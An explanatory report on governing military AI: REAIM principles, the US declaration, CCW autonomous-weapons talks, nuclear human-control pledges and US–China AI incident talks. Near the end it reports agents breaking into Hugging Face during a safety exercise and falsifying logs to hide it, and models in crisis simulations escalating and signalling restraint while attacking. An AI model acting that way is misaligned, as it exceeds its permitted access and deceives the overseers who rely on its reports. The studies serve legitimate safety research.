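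The A Coruña text contains 20 principles. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says they include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and control, risk assessments, robust testing, and training for military AI operators. Governments would also share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security". A defence ministry could apply most of these principles to a planning tool as written. None of those that Reuters listed is specific to general-purpose models, so a ministry would have to decide for itself whether "robust testing" requires retesting when a contractor replaces one model with another.

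About 60 countries endorsed each of the first two texts. The United States endorsed both, while China endorsed the one from The Hague but not the one from Seoul. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

### Why most governments did not sign in A Coruña

Several attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about their future relationship, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Another, Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

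The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments might be safer if they all restrained themselves, but each fears being the only one that does. He said Russia and China were moving very fast, which in his view made it urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

Support fell when the principles became more specific, which fits Afina's explanation but doesn't prove it. The United States had changed governments since Seoul, and its absence may have had more to do with the new administration than with the text. Some smaller countries may then have stayed out because the United States did.

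Reuters quoted no explanation from either the American or the Chinese government. Pearson thinks both see dominance in AI as central to their long-term power and that neither will give up an advantage to be cautious. That is plausible, but it does not explain why China signed in 2023 or why the United States signed twice. Both countries also stayed in the Geneva talks, where either can block a decision. They may therefore object less to discussing military AI than to endorsing a text written largely by others.

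### The American declaration

The United States also has its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It launched the first version, a list of twelve practices, at the Hague summit in February 2023. One practice was to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2023, after consulting other governments, the United States published a revised version with ten measures and no nuclear clause.

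The word "informing" made that clause unusually broad, because it would have covered software that briefs a leader as well as a system that launches a missile. The Seoul Blueprint contained almost the same sentence ten months later, so the idea was still acceptable to Washington.

For non-nuclear command, the declaration is the most useful of the military texts. American officials presented it as applying to decision-support systems as well as weapons. Its measures include senior oversight of applications with serious consequences, testing throughout a system's life, and training to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An officer approving dozens of targets an hour needs that training at least as much as a drone operator.

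Under one measure, states should ensure that each military AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses and that its engineers design it for those uses. A computer-vision model that finds vehicles can meet this standard, but general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT can't easily do so. Their makers designed them to handle almost any request, and Maven's users can build new functions around such models. A ministry could define the uses of each function instead of the model, but it would then have to keep track of the functions its own officers build.

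By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not binding and has no expiry date, so a government can ignore it without withdrawing. Pearson credits the Biden administration with leading the early diplomacy on military AI and writes that the Trump administration has since "torpedoed" such efforts. The declaration's current status is therefore doubtful, even though the United States, which sponsored it, uses AI in command more extensively than any other endorser.

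### How the Geneva talks define their subject

The CCW adds a protocol for each kind of weapon. Its five protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. States that want rules on AI under this treaty must therefore first describe a weapon, and it took them more than a decade to agree on a description.

They finally did so on 4 September 2026, in a consensus report from the treaty's expert group, which the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, examines the report's wording. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An attack falls outside the description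 if the people planning or carrying it out choose the specific target and the time.

Suppose a language model compiles a list of targets, and an officer picks one building from it and orders a strike for two o'clock. This strike does not involve an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target and the time. If the officer instead sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley, the drone is an autonomous weapon because it selects the target itself.

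Groups of targets are a harder case. Before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch stated his understanding of the text for the record, according to a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. He said that people choose a "specific group of targets" when they determine the grouping themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a category and leave the system to find its members, the system still counts as autonomous.

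If the language model identifies the formation and the officer approves it after a few seconds, a defence ministry would say that the officer determined the grouping by approving it. A critic could disagree, but the ministry would probably win the argument, because the report sets no minimum for how much thought an approval requires. The description therefore excludes decision support systems, in which a human formally makes the decision, however strongly the software steers it.

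Sari shows that the wording might cover some command software in another way. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that the weapon could not work without them. His example is a military weather station that helps a missile battery but is not necessary for firing. The final wording covers components "operating together", which could include a looser network in which one sensor finds a target, an analytical program processes the data, and a weapon acts on the result. Sari doubts In den Bosch's statement that the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

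On Sari's reading, a language model could become part of an autonomous weapon system if its output went to a drone that selected and attacked targets unaided, but not if it went to an officer who chose the target. Sari adds that, on this reading, assets that are not themselves weapons might require a legal review under Article 36, and that it isn't clear whether the drafters intended this.

In den Bosch also said that the description depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its designers intended. This makes it unclear whether the description covers a platform whose approval step is only a software setting. Critics could say that the platform is capable of attacking without approval even while the setting is on. Its owner could answer that a person still chooses the target and time of every actual attack. The owner's argument follows the text more closely, but it depends on nobody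 changing the setting.

### Rules that a targeting staff could use

The September report contains measures that would help officers who use decision-support systems. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site jpjj.jp that draws on the UN documents, reports that the experts want states to keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command and to guard against biased data, biased AI models and automation bias. The experts also agreed that responsibility for using such a weapon cannot pass to a machine. These measures apply only to autonomous weapons, although an officer with a list of 200 recommended targets is at least as exposed to automation bias as the operator of such a weapon.

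The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more detailed. It called for realistic simulations before deployment, interfaces that people can understand, and internal procedures for investigating incidents. It would also have had states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. A similar rule for decision-support systems would have applied when Palantir replaced the language models inside Maven, if those models affected target selection.

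The final report does not contain the rule on modifications in that form. At a preparatory meeting the following week, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects still missing from the report, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The American delegate said the group had needed more time to agree when and how states should review modifications. That is at least an admission that the question matters, and the expert group can return to it in 2027.

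Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, and that the final version also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Two years earlier in Seoul, the United States had endorsed a text under which people should be able to explain and trace the output of military AI. The Seoul text was probably easier to accept because it was not part of a process that might lead to a treaty.

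### The November conference

The expert group's mandate had been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and the treaty's parties had to decide at their Seventh Review Conference what to do with those elements. Support for negotiating had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces the growth from a joint statement by 42 countries in September 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in support, including a majority of the treaty's parties (70 of 128).

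In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that they wanted 25 days of talks over three sessions in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The proposal named no particular prohibitions, but it required negotiators to build on the agreed elements, so the protocol would also have kept the definition. Even if the proposal had succeeded completely, it would probably not have changed the situation of the officer with the list of targets.

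On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee added pressure by approving a resolution that called on the treaty's parties to proceed to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to jpjj.jp. The five opponents could not stop the resolution because the First Committee decides by majority, whereas a single opponent could block a decision at the review conference.

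The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Governments that agree to develop an instrument, rather than negotiate a protocol, have accepted that there should be a document but not that it should be a treaty.

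The new mandate gives the expert group ten days of meetings a year in 2027 and 2028. The main advance is that the group is now to write an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, instead of elements for one. It is then to recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The group must work by consensus, so a state that rejected a binding text in 2026 can block that recommendation in 2028.

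Løvold had predicted that the United States and Russia would seek voluntary measures, a consensus rule that amounted to a veto, and an extension without a firm deadline. They got the consensus rule, but the group has to report in 2028, three years earlier than the United States had proposed. Whether the measures will be voluntary or binding is still undecided.

The parties could not even agree on the conference's agenda or rules of procedure, so they never formally reviewed how the treaty and its existing protocols were working.

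### How the mandate was received

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but said the path to one was "still open", as Anews reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and said states had missed an opportunity. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

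The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots was harsher and called the mandate "watered-down". Midway through the conference, it had published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It also complained that delegations had shut civil society out of many discussions, according to Anews.

Nakamitsu and the campaigners differ mainly over what to compare the mandate with. It goes further than its predecessor but falls well short of what most parties wanted. As reported in the press, none of the three assessments included a complaint that the talks leave out software that advises a human. The Red Cross and the campaigners had spent years seeking a treaty on weapons, so it would have been odd for them to criticise its scope in the week they failed to secure it.

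### The case against a binding treaty

In a working paper of 4 November, summarised by jpjj.jp, the United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of the document by the end of 2029.

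The argument about revision is serious, and it would be even stronger for decision support, where a supplier can replace the model within months. But some rules become outdated faster than others. A treaty that prescribed a particular test for language models might be obsolete before it entered into force, while a duty to retest a system after a significant change would remain useful whatever technology the system used.

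Russia told the September preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. A promise of human control then gives other states little assurance, because a state could count a two-second approval as control.

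Türkiye accepted the September report but put on record that the word "must" in it refers only to obligations a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and it feared that agreed wording might later count as evidence of customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. It also insisted that nothing in the text should require anyone to share source code or training data. Any rule on commercial models in command would meet the same objection, because outsiders would need some of that information to judge how a model performs.

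India asked in September for a mandate that allowed enough time, and warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research. Japan wanted rules that all the main players could agree on. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so jpjj.jp argues that a treaty without the United States, China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but not its neighbours' weapons.

Austria, Switzerland and South Africa replied that another round of discussion would not resolve the issues still open after ten years of talks. Panama doubted that a group without a negotiating mandate was worth its cost and suggested cutting its meetings to five days a year, but the parties kept them at ten days.

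### A wide subject or the main powers

The two forums have opposite weaknesses. The table compares their texts and the American declaration.

| Text | Date | Support | United States | China | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action | February 2023 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed | Covered in general terms |
| Political Declaration | February 2023, revised November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Sponsor | Not endorsed | Covered |
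| Seoul Blueprint | September 2024 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Covered; names command and control |
| A Coruña principles | February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Covered in general terms |
| CCW expert report | September 2026 | Consensus | Accepted | Accepted | Outside, unless part of an autonomous weapon |
| CCW mandate | November 2026 | Consensus | Accepted | Accepted | Outside, unless part of an autonomous weapon |

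REAIM's subject covers command software. Its most serious loss is the United States, because the American armed forces are the best documented users of general-purpose models in command. The 35 signatories still have some influence as buyers. They include Britain, France, Germany and Canada, all members of NATO, which has bought Maven. These governments could ask for the testing and training they endorsed in A Coruña when they or NATO buy American software, and a supplier that wanted the sale would have a reason to agree.

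The main powers have stayed in the CCW because it cannot make decisions they oppose. Their presence would make any rule on decision support far more valuable, but it also makes one much harder to agree on. The September report drew its authority from consensus, which also allowed a few governments to remove explainability from it.

A party that wanted to raise command software in Geneva would have a small opportunity to do so. As Türkiye pointed out, the September description does not prejudge later understandings, and the "components" that Sari discusses need clarifying anyway. A government could propose that the instrument cover software that recommends targets to an autonomous weapon. It could perhaps also propose that states apply the measures against automation bias to other targeting software as good practice.

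Supporters of a treaty might be the first to object to including staff officers' software. They have two years to finish an instrument on a subject that took a decade to define, and a dispute over this software would help anyone who wanted the talks to fail. States that oppose new limits would have their own reasons to refuse. The experts next meet for five days, starting on 1 March 2027.

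## Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

Rival governments have found it easier to agree about AI in nuclear launch than in any other part of military command. The United States and China affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and India has since stated much the same principle. Leaders who never intended to give that decision to a machine give up nothing by making this pledge. Governments have found it much harder to agree on the software used to assess whether an attack is under way and to present leaders with options.

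### The pledge of November 2024

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). An official Chinese summary echoed this. The White House also said that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". That phrase could apply to any command software, but it sets no specific standard for armies to meet.

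Reaching that agreement took a year. Before Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that they were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) describes the hopes this raised, but the meeting led only to talks about AI risk. Those talks opened in Geneva in May 2024 and apparently did not cover nuclear decisions.

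GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that China declined to sign the Seoul Blueprint two months before Lima. The Blueprint's nuclear clause extended to actions that inform the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the sentence Xi accepted at Lima covered only "the decision" itself. The narrower wording probably helped secure his agreement, though China may also have preferred a pledge made directly to Washington to a text that other governments had drafted.

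The difference between actions and the decision matters in practice. Suppose an infrared satellite detects a hot plume in a rival's territory. A computer-vision program classifies the plume as a missile. A language model combines that finding with intelligence reports in a one-page brief, and another tool ranks the possible responses. The president has a few minutes to read the page and chooses the top-ranked response. The president has kept the pledge because a human made the decision, even if the program was wrong and the plume came from a burning fuel depot.

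In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. He intervened at the warning stage, which the 2024 pledge does not cover.

The United States checks a warning of an attack against a different kind of sensor, so that radar data can expose an error in satellite data. If one AI model interpreted both feeds, a single flaw in the model could produce the same error in both, and a rule that covers only the launch decision would not prevent this.

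The pledge also does not restrict what one country's AI may do to the other's command network, so both presidents could keep their promise and still start a war in a crisis caused by AI interference. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with such a network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

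The pledge has some value because it gives diplomats a sentence that both governments have accepted and could extend, and it would embarrass a future leader who wanted a system that could retaliate automatically. But neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe both the United States and China as opaque about AI's role in their nuclear command and attribute this to competition for strategic advantage.

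### What the General Assembly asked for

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), covers more than the launch decision. It demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over NC3 systems as a whole, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

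The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this principle into practice, and to rule out systems that would "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asked them to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they carry out those policies, and called for common understandings and confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other). A General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind states, even when it uses the word "demands".

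In the preamble, the Assembly expressed concern that AI could distort the setting in which leaders decide and shorten the time they have to respond. It named hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and automation bias. Both can affect a leader long before anyone considers a launch order.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

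The American delegation explained its position most fully when it voted against the broader resolution on military AI in the same session, warning of a path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, under Biden. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reasonably considers the vote on nuclear command consistent with this warning, but the delegation was talking about the broader resolution.

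That explanation does not work for France and Britain. Neither voted against the broader resolution or abstained on it, so they had no general objection to the UN discussing military AI. Resolution 80/23 takes note of their policy of keeping humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". They may have objected to the rest of the text, which repeatedly ties AI to the elimination of nuclear weapons and includes a request that governments publish their doctrine. Nuclear powers often vote against resolutions tied to eliminating nuclear weapons, and they guard the details of their doctrine.

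China abstained on a resolution in which the General Assembly quoted China's own pledge with approval. China had promised Biden only that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Assembly also wanted human oversight of every system that contributes to that decision, along with published policies. A government that keeps quiet about how it uses AI in nuclear command would have reason to make the narrower promise and avoid the broader requirements. Russia has more openly resisted new limits on military AI in general, and it voted against both resolutions, as did Israel and North Korea.

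The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes a split in the vote between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The governments asking for restrictions have no nuclear command systems of their own, though they have a legitimate interest in the subject because they would suffer from a nuclear war that began with a software error. But their 118 votes are weak evidence of what Washington, Moscow or Beijing would accept.

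### India's statement of October 2026

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for autumn 2026. On 19 October Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, told the First Committee that the use of AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", according to News India Times (2026). He added that India supported the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans".

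This brought India close to the American and Chinese position of 2024. Tewari acknowledged doubts about AI throughout nuclear command but stated a principle only for the final decision. India had abstained on the broader demand ten months earlier, and nothing in his statement suggests that its position had changed.

He also reaffirmed India's policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and said India was prepared to turn that policy into a multilateral legal arrangement. China also declares a no-first-use policy. Such a policy may reduce the danger from faulty AI warnings more than a promise of human control does, because a government that waits until a weapon has struck does not have to act on a satellite image within minutes. That protection would disappear if the government treated a warning of incoming missiles as proof that its enemy had already used nuclear weapons.

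The table sets the main pledges side by side. "Advice" here includes early warning and intelligence as well as recommendations.

| Text | Date | Support among nuclear-armed states | What humans should control | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Blueprint | September 2024 | Endorsed by the US; China did not sign | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Covered |
| Biden–Xi pledge | November 2024 | US and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |
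| Resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | None; six against, three abstained | NC3 systems, including those that use AI | Covered where it comes from NC3 systems |
| India's statement | October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |

Even the broad pledges leave a gap, because a leader in a crisis does not rely only on nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems. A brief from a general-purpose intelligence platform such as Maven, which is not considered a nuclear command system, might persuade a president that a rival is preparing to strike. A rule against that danger would have to cover the brief itself, for example by requiring staff to mark which findings came from a model and show the evidence behind them.

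### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the five recognised powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members normally meet every five years to review it. Before the 2022 conference, France, Britain and the United States submitted a working paper promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. They therefore raised AI in nuclear command with the treaty's members before Biden and Xi took it up, and in broader terms.

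The next review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an outcome document. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that members could not reach consensus even after the chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. A draft that short would have had little room for new rules on AI, and without it the members have no joint wording on AI to build on. Even an agreed document would not have covered India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

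The five recognised nuclear powers also consult each other in private. They can produce a joint text, such as their January 2022 declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of their views, found that all five increasingly recognised AI's implications for these systems, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Diplomats can ask privately about a rival's warning system without forcing an official to answer in public. But outsiders can learn little from such talks until the governments announce a result.

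The five had announced no joint pledge on AI in nuclear command by November 2026. According to the Ukrainian site Glavnoe, Russia had not publicly endorsed the principle that the United States and China affirmed in Lima. If Russia had reservations, the other four could not speak for the group.

Perry World House is optimistic about AI as a route to nuclear cooperation. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, but worry about AI has given governments a reason to talk. The centre considers the usual obstacles to an agreement overstated. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. Because AI comes largely from private companies, some of its standards and testing methods are already public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than those of a classified programme.

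The argument about testing is the stronger of the two. Two governments could agree to run a published test for errors on any model that summarises warnings, without showing each other their networks. The argument about slow adoption holds for nuclear systems but less well for the software around them. The Pentagon took years to adopt Maven, but Palantir replaced the language models inside it within months, so an agreement that applied to a named model would have been out of date before the next summit.

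Perry World House also explains that governments began with launch decisions because they find it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that fires a missile by itself, though it adds that they have not formally committed to renouncing one. It argues that AI affects militaries through their organisational training, doctrine and routines, which a pledge about the final decision does not cover.

### The Shenzhen declaration

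The leaders of China, Russia and the United States had a chance to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Eight days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported, citing unnamed sources, that talks among the three governments might lead to a commitment to control AI in the nuclear field. *中俄美据报争取在APEC会谈前 敲定核武领域AI议程*, an account of that report in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, says that officials had largely dropped North Korea's nuclear weapons and Ukraine from the agenda and turned to subjects on which they might agree, including AI in nuclear command and a possible joint statement against nuclear war.

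One of the newspaper's sources called an AI agreement a "simple result", since it would largely repeat what the parties had already said. Glavnoe, which relays this remark, also describes Russia as the more cautious party. The likely reason, given in Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, is that formal limits on nuclear command systems could reduce Russia's military freedom of action. Glavnoe also lists a ban on cyberattacks or AI-enabled attacks against nuclear command among the less likely agreements. The 2024 pledge does not cover such attacks.

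The declaration does not mention AI. Its full text, in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and objected to international courts that in their view abuse their jurisdiction. In the fourth point, they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

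Hilotin (2026) writes in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI. The declaration contains no such pledge, so he may have been referring to their remarks. Trump and Xi discussed AI separately. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary later described an understanding between them on the role of humans in major military operations. Russia was not a party to that understanding.

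None of the three governments publicly explained the omission. The newspaper's sources were right about the statement on nuclear war and about the absence of Ukraine, so officials probably did discuss AI. Russian reluctance would explain why AI was left out of a text that all three governments had to approve, even though the subject suited the United States and China. But the officials may also have run out of time, or the Americans and Chinese may have decided to discuss AI only with each other. The newspaper's 2023 report of an imminent ban shows that a subject on a draft agenda can take another year to reach a text, or fail to reach one.

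The promised dialogue could still take up AI, because a false warning is a nuclear risk. The declaration sets no date, format or list of topics for the dialogue. Vladimir Putin acknowledged afterwards that the text set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said only that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level.

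### What language models do in simulated crises

Two sets of simulated crises suggest that language models do not always recommend what a cautious adviser would. The gap between the launch decision and the advice behind it would then matter more than if the models gave only neutral summaries.

The earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, had language models govern eight imaginary countries. Each simulation used a single model for all eight and ran for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, the model chose from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Simulations started from a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers scored how far each country's actions escalated the conflict.

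All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even from the neutral start. They tended to build up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This makes the finding less alarming for commercial products, but it is a warning to armed forces that want to remove a supplier's restrictions.

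In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint while attacking. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

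Payne could compare what a model signalled with what it did, and measure how well it predicted its opponent and how far each game escalated. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they made the opponent back down. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew. At most, a losing model reduced the level of violence.

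Deadlines also affected GPT-5.2, which was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a known final turn. This is probably the most useful result for anyone who has to approve such software, because a ministry that tested a model only in exercises without a deadline could conclude that it was cautious and then use it in a crisis that had one.

These habits could influence a decision that remains formally human. For example, a staff officer might ask a model for five ways to respond to an ultimatum. If the model's answers rarely include concessions, all five options may be forms of pressure. A president who chose freely among them would still comply fully with the 2024 pledge.

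But neither experiment tested that situation, because the models played leaders rather than advisers. A model that fights hard when told to win a game might give balanced options when a general asks for them. The models' only information about the crisis was text that the researchers wrote, and no real population was at risk. Their training text includes novels and strategic theory in which crises often end in war, so they may have continued a familiar kind of story. Payne's 21 games show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often it would occur in other scenarios.

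Above all, no officers took part in the simulations. An experienced officer might notice that the model had left out every peaceful option and ignore its list, while a tired one might accept the list because it was well written and arrived quickly. Advice can also encourage restraint, since a model that listed the possible innocent causes of a warning might have helped someone in Petrov's position. The simulations cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

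Researchers could find out by giving two groups of officers the same simulated crisis, letting only one group consult a model, and comparing their recommendations. They would need to plant errors in the model's answers, count how many the officers caught, and repeat the exercise with a shorter time limit. Armed forces are in the best position to run such trials, and they could publish the error rates without revealing war plans.

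## The US–China talks on AI incidents and military decisions

In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. American officials said the talks produced a channel for each government to warn the other about AI accidents and an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. Both could apply to command software, but neither government has published enough detail to show whether they do.

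### Two accounts of the September summit

Economic officials held the preparatory talks. The political scientist Erica Lonergan writes in War on the Rocks (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York, where the Americans proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily on 21 September, describes the AI exchanges as part of trade consultations. That setting suits a discussion of chips and commercial models. But neither Bessent nor He runs an armed force, and a rule for software used in military targeting would eventually need the involvement of officials who do.

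Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

The Chinese readout, as Lonergan quotes it, is less specific about the process. It states that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent the technology's misuse, but the quoted passage includes no deadline or incident channel. It does include a principle missing from the American passages she quotes, that "AI must be kept under human control".

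The two governments also use different names for the subject. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, but English versions of the Chinese statements still used "AI". The difference is harmless as long as everyone means the same technology. But if a later text used "super intelligence" in its usual sense, a defence ministry could argue that the text did not cover an ordinary chatbot in a headquarters.

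China's phrase about human control is as ambiguous as the similar wording in the AI safety statements. It could mean that people can stop a system that misbehaves, or that a person decides on each attack. Chinese officials have applied the idea to armed forces before, and in June the disarmament ambassador Shen Jian told a UN meeting that weapons should remain under human control, according to AsiaOne. But the September sentence doesn't specify which people should control what, so a general staff could accept it without changing anything.

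### What counts as an incident

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several American analysts what the channel might cover, and their answers differed considerably.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects notifications when an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. In one recent case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

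Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would base the test on harm. He thinks the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as a hospital shutdown caused by an AI system's accidental cyberattack. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

None of these descriptions clearly covers a mistake in ordinary military use. If an officer asks a chatbot about a building and the chatbot wrongly calls it a barracks, no agent has broken into anything and nobody intended an attack with AI. The mistake might meet Chan's test once a missile hit the building, but a warning would then be too late to prevent the strike.

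The two governments also haven't settled how to report AI incidents to each other. Triolo says each would first have to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. The White House Accord did little to establish domestic reporting because it left the companies to regulate themselves.

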